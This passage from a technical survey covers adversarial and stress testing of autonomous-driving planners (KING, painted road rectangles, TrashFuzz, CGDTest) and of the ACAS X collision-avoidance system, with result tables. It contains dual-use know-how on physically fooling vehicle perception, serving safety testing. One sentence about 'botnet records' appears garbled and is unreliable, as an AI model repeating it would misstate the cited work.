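- ψ ← ψ + (v/L)·tan(δ)·Δt
- v ← v + a·Δt

Here a is the acceleration, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. Suppose a car with L = 2.5 metres is travelling at 10 metres a second, and each time step is a quarter of a second, as in KING. Steering by 0.02 radians (a little over one degree) for one step turns the car by 0.02 radians, and it drifts about 35 centimetres sideways over the next seven steps. Halving the steering angle halves the drift, and a gradient attack needs this smooth response.

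Searching over controls also enforces a constraint on the motion, because every sequence of moderate steering and acceleration values gives a path that the model car can drive. If an attack changed the car's positions directly, it could slide the car sideways or make it jump, and the path would then need repair. The Carlini-Wagner attack similarly uses a tanh substitution to keep pixel values in their valid range.

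The loss has three terms:

minimise (distance from the test car to the nearest attacking car) + λ × (penalty for attacking cars too close to one another) + γ × (penalty for leaving the road).

The distance shrinks steadily as a crash approaches, so the zero in the last row of the first table never enters the gradient. Success in KING still depends on the real outcome. The outlines of the test car and an attacking car must overlap, and the attempt fails if an attacking car leaves the road or hits another attacker.

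### The route that KING drops

An attacking car's steering affects the distance directly by changing the attacking car's own position. The new position also affects the distance indirectly, by changing the picture the test car sees and therefore how its planner drives. KING computes gradients only for the direct effect.

Suppose the attacker moves one metre closer. Along the direct route, the distance changes by −1 metre, which is the figure KING uses. If the test car brakes and regains 0.3 metres, the true change is −0.7, so KING's figure has the right sign and roughly the right size. If the test car reacts strongly and regains 1.2 metres, the true change is +0.2, so KING's figure has the wrong sign. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect route to matter more as driving software becomes harder to attack.

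The simulation still includes the test car's reactions, so the car was free to respond in every crash that KING reports. Athalye and colleagues took a similar approach to defences that round pixels, using the true model on the forward pass and an approximation on the backward pass.

In the main experiments, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV, a neural planner that receives an exact bird's-eye map of its surroundings. That map is differentiable, so they could also compute the full gradient for comparison. They used 80 routes with one, two or four attacking cars and gave each search 180 seconds per route on one graphics card. With four cars over 80 time steps, there are 640 numbers to choose. The table gives the share of routes on which each search found a valid crash.

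| Search | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct route | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 1.90 |
| KING, both routes | 81.25% | 76.25% | 80.00% | 79.17% | 3.26 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD (gradient estimated from queries) | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | 4.43 |

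KING's paper reports a 20% relative advantage over black-box search, which is a difference of 14 percentage points from CMA-ES. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier trials, reached about 65%, slightly below random search. Random search's strong result suggests that many of these junctions were easy to turn into crashes. KING was barely faster than CMA-ES in reaching a crash on half of the routes (7.8 seconds against 8.2), but its lead was clearer with four cars (6.4 seconds against 9.4).

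The full gradient did worse than the partial one because it took longer to compute, allowing about 55 rounds in 180 seconds compared with about 95 for the partial gradient. With four cars, the full gradient did better, but only by one route in 80.

Dropping the indirect gradient route also lets KING attack systems that have no gradient along it. TransFuser drives using CARLA's simulated camera and lidar, which aren't differentiable, and KING still found crashes in about 80% of scenarios with four attacking cars. Both planners crashed on about 17% of routes in CARLA's hand-written scenarios at busy junctions.

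Hanselmann and colleagues then trained AIM-BEV further on about 240 of the KING scenarios mixed with ordinary traffic. Its crash rate on other KING scenarios, which had been 100% by construction, fell to 29%. Further training on ordinary traffic alone lowered it to 57%, so much of that drop was not due to training on the attacks. The attacking cars follow fixed paths once the search ends, so a planner that drives a little differently may no longer be in their way. The hand-written scenarios are better evidence that training on the attacks helped. The crash rate on those fell from 17% to 8% when the further training included KING scenarios, and rose to nearly 20% when it used only ordinary traffic.

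### Paint on the road

An attacker who could alter a camera's output directly would not need gradients through a simulator. A neural network that steers from camera images has a gradient for every pixel, so FGSM and PGD apply to it as they do to any image classifier. The effect of a wrong steering angle on one frame is less clear, because once the car begins to swerve, the camera captures a new view of the road and the software may steer back.

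In *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) tested attacks that have to work despite this correction. Their attacker paints rectangles on the road and chooses the size, position, angle and colour of each, which takes 7 numbers per rectangle, or 35 for five. They attacked the camera-based steering network supplied with CARLA.

CARLA can't differentiate the camera image with respect to the paint, so Yang and colleagues built an approximation by pasting the rectangles into recorded video, a technique called image compositing. They recorded the unpainted road on four drives, one normal and three with small random changes to the steering. For every frame, they worked out where each point on the road appears in the picture and how a colour on the road appears there. The software can then paste a set of rectangles into each frame with the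 right perspective and compute how every pixel depends on them.

The picture has an exact derivative with respect to the colours but not the shapes, because, except in a thin border, each pixel is either inside a rectangle or outside it. For the backward pass, the method treats a shape as a blend of two neighbouring ones. If the permitted widths are whole numbers and the current width is 12.3, the blend is 70% of the picture with width 12 and 30% of the one with width 13. The method uses the difference between those two pictures as the derivative. The steering network always receives the picture with the true width.

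Yang and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one that used Bayesian optimisation and ran the simulator at every step. They gave each method 1,000 steps on each of 40 stretches of road, then drove the car through the painted scenes in CARLA. Deviation measures how far the car's path moved from its normal one. The penalty is CARLA's own score, with 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

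| Rectangles | Deviation, Bayesian | Deviation, gradient | Penalty, Bayesian | Penalty, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 4.30 | 5.21 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 4.53 | 6.03 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.33 | 4.70 | 7.43 |

The gradient attack used the extra freedom that more rectangles give an attacker, but Bayesian optimisation hardly did. The gradient attack was also faster, taking about four hours per road compared with more than 22 for Bayesian optimisation, because it called the simulator only 74 times to prepare its recordings.

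These are failures of the whole driving system, at least in simulation. The car had no penalties on any of these roads before the paint was added, and an average of 7.43 is more than the penalty for one collision with another car. The five-rectangle patterns also kept average penalties of about 5.5 in cloud, rain and evening light, although Yang and colleagues had designed them for a clear noon. Preparing for the car's corrections also increased the deviation, which for five rectangles was 1.33 with four recorded drives and 0.99 with one.

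The target was easy to attack by current standards because it was a single network that steered from camera images, with no other sensor to check them against. The same experiment could give a much weaker result on a newer planner.

### A stand-in made from the planner's own parts

For newer planners, generating the camera images takes more compute than any other step. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) use a video generator that produces realistic footage for six cameras. Generating one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics card. They estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes. This is consistent with testing about 60 candidates per scene at 1.4 hours each, which comes to 4,200 GPU-hours.

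KING's approach would leave both the image and the planner out of the gradient. A modern planner has a perception part, which turns images into internal features, and a planning head, which turns those features into a path. Seyam and colleagues copy the planning head unchanged and replace the perception part with a small network, the adapter, which produces the same kind of features from an exact description of the scene. They train only the adapter, to match both the real planner's features and its paths. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86 to 92 million for the two planners in the study, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

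A surrogate with perfect perception works only if the planners crash because of poor planning, since it would miss crashes caused by failing to detect the other car. In closed-loop tests, where the planner's decisions affect its next inputs, DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its crashes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

DiffusionDrive also proposes several paths and follows the one with the highest score. A small change in the scene can make it switch paths, and the gradient of the chosen path does not capture that switch. Seyam and colleagues replace the choice with a weighted blend, the same kind of relaxation that text attacks use for words.

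The attack then adjusts the acceleration and steering of one car, the attacker, through a bicycle model. One loss term pulls the attacker towards the path that the surrogate plans, and another makes both cars reach the meeting point at the same time. Other terms keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits on steering and jerk.

Gradient descent alone tends to find the same crash repeatedly. A cut-in and a head-on approach are separated by harmless driving, so small steps from one rarely lead to the other. Seyam and colleagues therefore run the attack inside MAP-Elites, a search that collects good solutions of many different kinds. Its grid divides the angle of approach and the difference in the cars' arrival times into five ranges each, and each of the 25 cells keeps only the attack that comes closest to the test car. The search can keep a near miss from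 an unusual angle even when it has found a more dangerous cut-in, because the two occupy different cells. It runs up to 60 gradient attacks of 40 steps on each scene, then selects the closest attack from the whole grid.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours for 50 scenes, and rendering those scenes took another 70. The estimate of 4,300 hours for a gradient-free search is, if anything, low, because it assumes only 60 trials to choose a whole sequence of controls.

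The surrogate imitates the real planners only moderately well. When it predicted a crash on real recordings, the real SparseDrive also crashed 60% of the time and the real DiffusionDrive 67%, compared with a crash rate of about 1.5% across all recordings. It missed nearly half of the real planners' crashes. In the finished attack scenes, the real SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 and the real DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. Counting successes against the surrogate alone would therefore overstate the danger of these scenes, and treating them as a full list of failures would miss many others.

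The scenes worked well as training data. After each planner trained further on the 50 scenes made for it, SparseDrive's crash rate in a separate closed-loop benchmark fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell only to 30.8%. The gradient evidently exposed weaknesses specific to each planner, which scripted scenes and KING's direct route could not do to the same degree. The size of that advantage is still uncertain because the results cover only two planners and one benchmark.

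### Which crashes count as errors

If an oncoming car swerves into the test car's lane three metres ahead, the cars will collide whatever the planner does. A crash is therefore the planner's error only if another action would have avoided it, and this is how the fifth condition, an unchanged correct answer, applies to traffic.

Hanselmann and colleagues checked this by having a rule-based driver with full information attempt each scenario, and it could not find an escape in about 20% of them. Seyam and colleagues searched for an escape path that stays on the road and passes the attacker with four metres to spare, after a one-second reaction time. They discarded 15% of their attacks because no such path existed.

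Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use a formula that they can evaluate at every moment of a scenario. Two cars driving towards each other at speeds v₁ and v₂, with maximum braking b₁ and b₂, need a distance of

v₁²/(2b₁) + v₂²/(2b₂)

to stop. At 15 metres a second each and braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, that is 30 metres. If the gap is 24 metres, braking alone can't prevent the crash, which is 0.8 seconds away at constant speed. Steering still might. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared moves 1.6 metres in that time, which may or may not be enough to clear the other car.

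The formula computes a single score by starting at 1 and subtracting the shortfall in each direction as a fraction of the distance required. In the example, the lengthwise shortfall is 6 metres out of 30, or 0.2. If the cars can still clear each other sideways, the score is 0.8 and the crash counts as avoidable. A crash with a score below zero counts as unavoidable. The calculation assumes instant reactions and full braking, so it counts as avoidable some crashes that Seyam and colleagues would exclude because they assume a one-second delay.

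ScenePilot trains its attacking car by reinforcement learning, without gradients through the simulator. Training rewards the attacker for putting the test car at risk while a physical score stays above a threshold, and switches to restoring the score whenever it falls below the threshold or is about to. In red-light scenarios, the full method caused crashes in 93% of runs, compared with 75% for an attacker limited only by the physical score and 37% for one limited only by an estimate of the test car's risk. Ruan and colleagues explain that the attacker limited by the risk estimate stayed mostly within what the test cars could handle, while the one limited by the physical score settled on a few extreme manoeuvres that didn't work equally well against every driver.

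High rates like these depend heavily on the driver being tested. The three test drivers in ScenePilot's main experiments receive only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the rate of turning, and whether a vehicle is directly ahead. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side, and they crashed in 89% of scenarios on average.

Ruan and colleagues also made 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's rule-based autopilot with each of two methods, ScenePilot and KING, and replayed them with other drivers. These are the crash rates:

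| Driver | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, the original target | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| Average of all seven drivers | 38% | 49% |

KING had caused crashes on 82.5% of routes when it attacked AIM-BEV directly, but the scenarios it made for the autopilot caused AIM-BEV no crashes. This fits Seyam and colleagues' finding that attacks are specific to the planner they were made for. Both methods mostly failed against the autopilot, and two crashes in a hundred are too few to show which is better. The autopilot is a rule-based driver that brakes reliably, and KING's direct gradient should be least accurate for such drivers, though this experiment didn't measure the gradient.

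### Drivable, lawful and believable

Even an avoidable crash can be one that no real driver would cause. KING's loss has no term for ordinary driving, only penalties for leaving the road and for attackers getting too close to one another. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their scenarios are likely to occur often. A realism term would make the attackers more believable but would rule out some of the crashes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write in *KG-ASG* that several later generators, including SAGE, try to raise both the success rate and the realism of the traffic.

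Wang and colleagues' own method applies the rules as a pass-or-fail test for each path. It starts from recorded traffic and a set of candidate paths for each nearby vehicle. A language model trained on descriptions of typical accidents selects the kind of collision to aim for and the car that should cause it. It can also assign up to two supporting cars, which may block the test car's escape but must not touch it. The software then discards every path that leaves the road, breaks a traffic signal, exceeds limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, or endangers other vehicles. From the rest, it picks the paths that best fit the planned collision.

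KG-ASG's reported success rate is 92.6%, or 92.4% when an attack must also satisfy the physical limits and the traffic rules. PGD lost every success when its botnet records were repaired after the search, but KG-ASG discards invalid paths before it chooses, so it selects the best permitted path. This depends on having enough candidates, because the attack would fail if none of the permitted paths led to a collision.

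Both percentages come from tests in which the test car replays its recorded journey without reacting. They show that a lawful, drivable path to a collision usually exists, but they don't measure how well any driving software would avoid one. Wang and colleagues also tested three controllers that do react, and when an attack failed, they reran the search using what had happened in the failed attempt. This raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, so a fair number of the original attacks had failed once the test car could respond.

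## Road scenes, traffic laws and search without gradients

Unlike steering, much of a street does not vary smoothly. Sun, Poskitt and Sun (2024), in *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?*, attack a driving system with ordinary roadside objects such as bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants. Their tool, TrashFuzz, searches for objects and positions that make the car break a traffic law. The main target was Apollo 7.0, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, running in the LGSVL simulator.

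An attack can easily vary roadside objects without changing the correct answer. For example, a car must stop at a red light however many bins are on the pavement. This is harder with other traffic, because a car that swerves can make a crash unavoidable.

### Why an object's type has no gradient

TrashFuzz describes each object with four numbers: its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the right, its rotation and its type. One of its scenes has a bench 25.04 metres ahead and 2.63 metres to the right, rotated by 25.78 degrees. The type is the object's number in a library of 3D models, and the order of these numbers has no meaning, as with road users numbered 1, 2 and 3.

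A one-hot encoding would remove this false order, but the simulator would still have to load one model or another. Position, however, varies smoothly, and moving a bin by 10 centimetres changes the camera image slightly. TrashFuzz still has no gradient for position, because it treats Apollo as a black box and uses only the perception system's output and the car's motion.

Trying everything is impossible. Sun and colleagues point out that 10 places with 10 possible objects in each already give 10 billion scenes.

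### Placement rules as executable checks

Objects in the middle of the road would cause trouble for any driver, so TrashFuzz follows 12 placement rules. They come from Singapore's codes for street works and tree planting, and from three waste companies' advice on putting out bins. Each rule becomes a formula over distances and sizes, and the software returns true or false for a given scene. For example:

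- A tree must stand more than 3 metres from a lamp post.
- A bin must stand at least half a metre from other objects.
- A bin must be off the road, and it may stand on a footpath only if the path is more than 1.5 metres wider than the bin.

When Sun and colleagues placed objects at random in a 150 by 60 metre area, 56% of scenes with one object passed every check, but only 1.6% of scenes with seven did. That is close to 0.56 to the seventh power, the rate expected if each object passed or failed independently. TrashFuzz makes only changes that keep the scene within the rules, so all its scenes pass. Its search doesn't need gradients, so it can use true-or-false checks, which have no gradient, unlike the penalties used on loan records.

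A formula can also fail to capture the rule it encodes. One rule is that nothing may stand between a bin and the road. Its formula requires the distance from the bin to an object, plus the distance from that object to the road, to exceed the distance from the bin to the road. If these are distances between points, any object that isn't exactly on the straight line would pass, even a bench a few centimetres to one side. All the random scenes passed this check, even those with seven objects.

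### Turning a traffic law into a number

Traffic laws describe behaviour over time. Signal temporal logic expresses them as comparisons, such as "gap > 2", combined with "and", "or" and "not" and with words for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It also gives each recorded drive a margin, called robustness, which is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it.

For "gap > 2", the margin at one moment is the gap minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

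Suppose the rule is "always keep more than 2 metres", and the car records gaps of 8, 5 and 3.5 metres. The margins are 6, 3 and 1.5, and the margin for the whole drive is the smallest of these, 1.5. If the last gap were 1.2 metres, the margin would be −0.8. A search can lower this number step by step, which it can't do with a verdict of "legal" or "illegal".

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) explain in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* that any other drive that stays within the margin of the recorded one gets the same verdict. Here, the rule still holds if every gap changes by less than 1.5 metres. But the margin doesn't measure how much a change in the scene will alter the drive. Moving a bin by 10 centimetres could change a gap by much more than 1.5 metres if the software then mistakes the bin for a pedestrian.

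### What the minimum hides

The gradient of that margin with respect to the three gaps is (0, 0, 1). An attack that cuts the first gap from 8 metres to 4 has made progress, but the margin is still 1.5. Black-box search has the same problem because it receives the same unchanged margin.

Joining rules with "and" hides information in the same way. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues use a rule that the car must always keep its time to collision above a threshold for bicycles, pedestrians and animals. If the margins are 1.2, 0.9 and 4 seconds, the combined margin is the smallest, 0.9. A manoeuvre that reduces the bicycle's margin to 0.95 leaves the combined margin unchanged. When the margins have different units, which one counts can be arbitrary. A speed margin of 0.5 metres a second hides a gap margin of 1.5 metres simply because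 0.5 is the smaller number.

Sun and colleagues reduce the problem with a method from LawBreaker, an earlier tool for testing driving software against traffic laws. The method splits a law into violation goals, each describing one way to break it. For example, "always A and B" becomes "always A" and "always B", which the search tracks separately. The 24 Chinese traffic laws in the main test give 82 goals. Within each goal, the value of "always" still depends only on the worst moment.

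### What TrashFuzz calls a gradient

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Simulate the current scene and compute the margin for every goal not yet violated.
2. For each object, make a copy of the scene in which that object has changed at random within the placement rules, and simulate the copy.
3. Save any scene that violates a goal, and cross that goal off the list.
4. Give each copy a score, and base the next round on the one with the highest score.

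The score is the size of

(margin before − margin after) / (encoding before − encoding after).

Sun and colleagues call this ratio a gradient and describe the search as both greedy and gradient-guided. They estimate the margin's average slope between two scenes from two simulated drives, without differentiating Apollo or the simulator. The search uses this slope only to choose which random change to build on. Unlike PGD, it never steps along the slope.

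The ratio depends heavily on units. The paper doesn't specify how to divide by a list of numbers, so the example below changes one field at a time. The margin starts at 1.5, and all the figures are invented.

| Change | Change in encoding | New margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin moved by half a metre | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Bench turned by 90 degrees | 90 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Tree (number 12) replaced by a bench (number 2) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

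The search picks the bin, even though that change left the car furthest from a violation. If the library listed the tree next to the bench, the same replacement would score 1.0 and be picked instead. Random variation between simulated drives also affects the score more for small moves, because the ratio divides it by a small number. The search compares only the size of the ratio, not its sign, so it can pick a change that makes the car safer.

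### Fifteen of 24 laws

Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. LawBreaker, which changes how other vehicles and pedestrians behave, had made it break 14 of those 15. In most of the TrashFuzz scenes, Apollo hesitated and failed to proceed. It classified some bins as pedestrians or bicycles, and it could mistake two bins close together for a vehicle. A few scenes were more dangerous. In one, the bins overloaded the perception system, and Apollo misclassified a red light as green and drove through it.

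Sun and colleagues then compared TrashFuzz's search with LawBreaker's genetic search. Both placed roadside objects under the same rules, with a budget of 620 simulated drives. The table shows the average number of goals violated, out of 82, over four repetitions.

| Objects | Genetic search | TrashFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 (no search) | 7 (no search) |
| 1 | 11.25 | 13.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.75 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 |
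| 7 | 18.25 | 19.75 |

Apollo violated 7 goals on average with no objects, so about a third of the violations with seven objects might have happened without them. The paper doesn't report which laws Apollo broke without objects, so the 15 can't all be attributed to the bins and benches.

TrashFuzz averaged more goals than the genetic search at every number of objects from one to seven, but only by about two, and the individual results overlap. With seven objects, TrashFuzz ranged from 17 to 22 goals and the genetic search from 15 to 23. The comparison also lacks a search that places objects at random within the rules. Without one, it's unclear how much the slope estimate contributes, since KING's tests on moving cars showed that random search can be strong.

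The overloading failures may also depend on the computer. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept the average delay of every Apollo module below a tenth of a second, and reproduced each problem at least three times. They still can't rule out that the test set-up influenced the results.

### Covering arrays

When a scene has only discrete choices, a tester can plan the tests in advance. A covering array of strength t is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t fields. With three road users, two light colours and two kinds of weather, there are 12 possible scenes. Six are enough to include every pair of values:

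| Road user | Light | Road surface |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Red | Dry |
| Car | Green | Wet |
| Cyclist | Red | Wet |
| Cyclist | Green | Dry |
| Pedestrian | Red | Dry |
| Pedestrian | Green | Wet |

These tests will catch a failure that occurs whenever the road is wet and the light is green, but they will miss one that occurs only with a cyclist, a red light and a dry road together, because no test contains all three.

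Tuncali and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures. That figure may not apply to neural networks, whose errors need not come from a few branches in a program.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one car follows another under automatic cruise control. The driver in front chooses an acceleration and either a normal or a sport driving mode at each of 201 moments. The modes alone allow 2²⁰¹ sequences, a number with 61 digits, yet 11 tests can cover every combination of modes at any two moments. But those tests would probably miss a crash that required one particular pattern of modes over ten moments.

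### Falsification

Covering arrays also need a fixed list of values, so they can test speeds of 10 and 15 metres a second and miss a crash that happens only at 12.3. Tuncali and colleagues therefore combine them with falsification, which searches for a drive with a negative margin:

minimise margin(drive), over all drives that the permitted scenes can produce.

The covering array handles discrete choices such as the colours of other cars, and falsification can then adjust the continuous values. The optimiser needs only the margin from each simulated drive. The 2018 paper uses the margin to guide a random search of the whole space, because the problem has many local minima.

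Scenarios with a margin near zero can be more useful than those with the most negative margin. In that study, a large negative margin means a high-speed collision, which may have been unavoidable. Tuncali and colleagues instead minimise the margin's absolute value to find collisions at very low speed. These "glancing" cases lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and a slightly better driver could have avoided many of them.

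Song and colleagues use the same kind of margin in ACERO, which searches for manoeuvres by one attacking car. It moves towards a violation through small improvements, under seven rules that keep the attacker legal and undamaged. ACERO found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Grouping similar paths reduced these 341 attacks to 28 distinct ones. A raw count of failures can therefore reflect how often a search returns to the same weakness more than how many weaknesses there are.

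### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to every drive so far, whereas greedy search and hill climbing make little use of old results. The model predicts the margin of an untested scene and how uncertain that prediction is.

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one scene, and a margin of 4 with a standard deviation of 3 for another. A common rule subtracts two standard deviations from each predicted margin, which gives 2 and −2. The second scene is more likely to reveal a violation, so the search simulates it next and then updates the model.

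This is attractive when each drive is slow to simulate and there are few fields. It worked less well on the larger traffic problems described earlier, with KING's attacking cars and the painted rectangles. Object types are also difficult to handle because the model needs a measure of how similar two scenes are. If it treats all types as equally different, simulating a drive past a red bin improves its predictions for a green bin no more than for a tree.

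*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* describes a method that also uses earlier simulations to choose new ones. The method looks for scenes where a black-box system changes from one mode of performance to another, which is similar to searching for glancing collisions.

### Compiling rules into a loss

Logical rules can also guide a gradient attack. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) turns rules into penalties, much as C-PGD does for loan records. Both methods add the penalties for conditions joined by "and", but for "or" *CGDTest* multiplies them, while C-PGD takes the smaller one. The attack combines the result with a loss for the targeted wrong answer and follows the gradient.

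Sums and products keep information that a minimum discards. To break "always keep more than 2 metres", the gap must be 2 metres or less in at least one moment, which is an "or" over time. The loss for this "or" multiplies the margins above 2 metres, so gaps of 8, 5 and 3.5 metres give 6 × 3 × 1.5 = 27. Slightly reducing each gap lowers the loss at rates of 4.5, 9 and 18 per metre respectively, so all three moments contribute and the closest one counts most. On long drives, the product can become too large to compute. A hundred moments with a margin of 3 metres each would give a loss of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number.

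Discrete choices are still a problem because the loss rises between permitted values, as it did with C-PGD's penalty on the loan term. Every quantity in a rule must also be differentiable. CGDTest could not search for bin positions through Apollo without a differentiable surrogate, and even then the object types would need a continuous relaxation.

The method worked well on neural networks that classify images. Nagisetty and colleagues gave each tool up to 600 seconds per problem and added up the times, with a penalty of 1,200 seconds for each failure. Lower totals are better, and a dash means that the tool couldn't accept the rule. "Disguised" images must keep the original label in second place, and "flow" images may differ from the original only by a slight bend or shift.

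| Tool | L-infinity limit | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| AutoAttack | 17,459 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 19,713 | – | – |
| FGSM | 43,221 | – | – |
| Genetic search | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |

A random search scored 780,000 on each of the last two rules, the penalty for failing all 650 problems. At the same penalty of 1,200 per failure, CGDTest failed on at most 119 disguised images and at most 37 flow images. The dashes describe the tools as supplied, but a researcher could write a special loss for either rule by hand, so CGDTest's advantage is partly convenience.

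Nagisetty and colleagues also tested CGDTest on 100 tweets, using a model that detects offensive language. They turned each tweet into continuous numbers, allowed changes only where names appeared, and decoded the result back into text. They had to discard outputs in which decoding had altered other words. CGDTest, which uses gradients, succeeded on 73% of the tweets, about the same as the best specialised search, a gradient-free method called PSO (74%). HotFlip succeeded on 67%.

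### Guarantees and scale

These methods differ in what a tester can conclude when they finish and in how fast the work grows.

| Method | What it guarantees | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| TrashFuzz's greedy search | Each saved scene passes the coded rules and violates a goal in the simulator | One drive per object in each round, plus one, so 620 drives allow about 77 rounds with seven objects |
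| Bayesian optimisation | Nothing about failures it hasn't found after a limited number of drives | The model needs many more drives as fields are added, and fitting its usual form takes time that grows with the cube of the number of drives |
| Covering array of strength t | The tests include every combination of listed values for any t fields | At least vᵗ tests if each field has v options, and only slowly with the number of fields |
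| Falsification | A negative margin is a real violation in the simulator | Depends on the optimiser, with one drive per candidate |
| CGDTest | An accepted result satisfies the written rules, before any decoding | One combined gradient per step, however many inputs there are, but an unknown number of steps |

Only the covering array supports a conclusion when no test fails. For ten fields with ten options each, a pairwise array needs at least 100 tests, while testing every combination would take 10 billion. If every test in the array passes and the simulator is deterministic, no pair of the listed values is enough by itself to cause a failure.

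For a neural network alone, verification tools can prove that no input breaks a rule. CGDTest was the only tool in a 2022 verification competition that could not give such proofs, and it still came fifth of 11, scoring 408 to the winner's 1,275. Nagisetty and colleagues report that verification tools struggle with large networks. A complete driving system, with its sensors and simulator, is much harder to analyse than a single network.

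## Aircraft encounters and games with only legal actions

An adversary inside a simulation or a game chooses actions, such as a pilot's next turn or the next stone on a board, rather than editing the input directly. The simulator or the rules determine what follows, so the adversary can only create situations that are reachable, and the results need no repair. KING chose steering actions this way by following a gradient through a simple motion model. The adversaries below have no gradient through the system they attack and instead learn from whole simulated encounters or games.

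### Stress testing a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X watches nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level when a collision looks possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as compiled programs with a hidden internal state. The tests looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These are rare. In almost six million simulated encounters with a later prototype, the probability of one was about 1 in 5,700.

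The simulator draws each pilot's acceleration, climb rate and turn rate from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. Adaptive stress testing lets an adversary choose these values, called disturbances. The simulated pilot obeys ACAS X's first instruction five seconds after it is issued, so from then on the adversary controls the turns but not the climb.

Lee and colleagues treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard description of choices made in sequence. It has a state s (the aircraft and everything inside the software), an action x (the next second's disturbance), a rule for moving to the next state (the simulator) and a reward. The adversary looks for the disturbances that

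maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, subject to: the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision,

where p(x | s) is how likely the pilot model makes disturbance x in state s. As with the earliest image attacks, a yes-or-no condition gives a search no hint that it is getting closer. The reward therefore has three parts:

- for each second of flight, ln p(x | s);
- at the end, if a near-collision happened, a fixed bonus R;
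- at the end, if none happened, −d, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihoods, so the first part favours ordinary flying. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, testers generally set R to 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uneventful encounter has a log-likelihood of −10 and a closest distance of 600 feet, so it scores −610. A near-collision with a log-likelihood of −40 scores −40, and a likelier one with a log-likelihood of −25 scores −25, the highest of the three. If distance is measured in nautical miles, though, 600 feet is about 0.1, and the uneventful encounter scores −10.1, higher than both near-collisions. The tester has to choose R and the units so that any failure scores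 higher than any encounter without one.

### Tree search over random seeds

The search can't access ACAS X's internal state, so it can't save a moment of an encounter and come back to it. But all the simulator's randomness comes from a number generator whose output is determined by its starting value, the seed. The adversary picks a seed for each second and can return to any moment by replaying the seeds from the beginning.

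Seeds are about as far from pixels as an input can get. Seed 8 might produce a gentle turn and seed 9 a steep dive, so no step between seeds is small, and the slope of the reward with respect to the seed has no meaning. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such slope. It builds a tree of seed sequences by repeating four steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds already in the tree, preferring those that have led to high rewards or that the search has rarely tried.
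2. On reaching a moment that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Choose random seeds from there to the end of the encounter.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every seed followed within the tree.

In the first step, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to this moment and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose N is 100. A seed with an average of −300 over 40 tries gets −266, and a seed with an average of −330 over 4 tries gets −223, so the search gives the second another chance.

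There are too many seeds to try each one even once, so the search limits how many it considers at each moment and raises the limit slowly, to about 25 after 100 visits.

### Near-collisions in 18 of 100 searches

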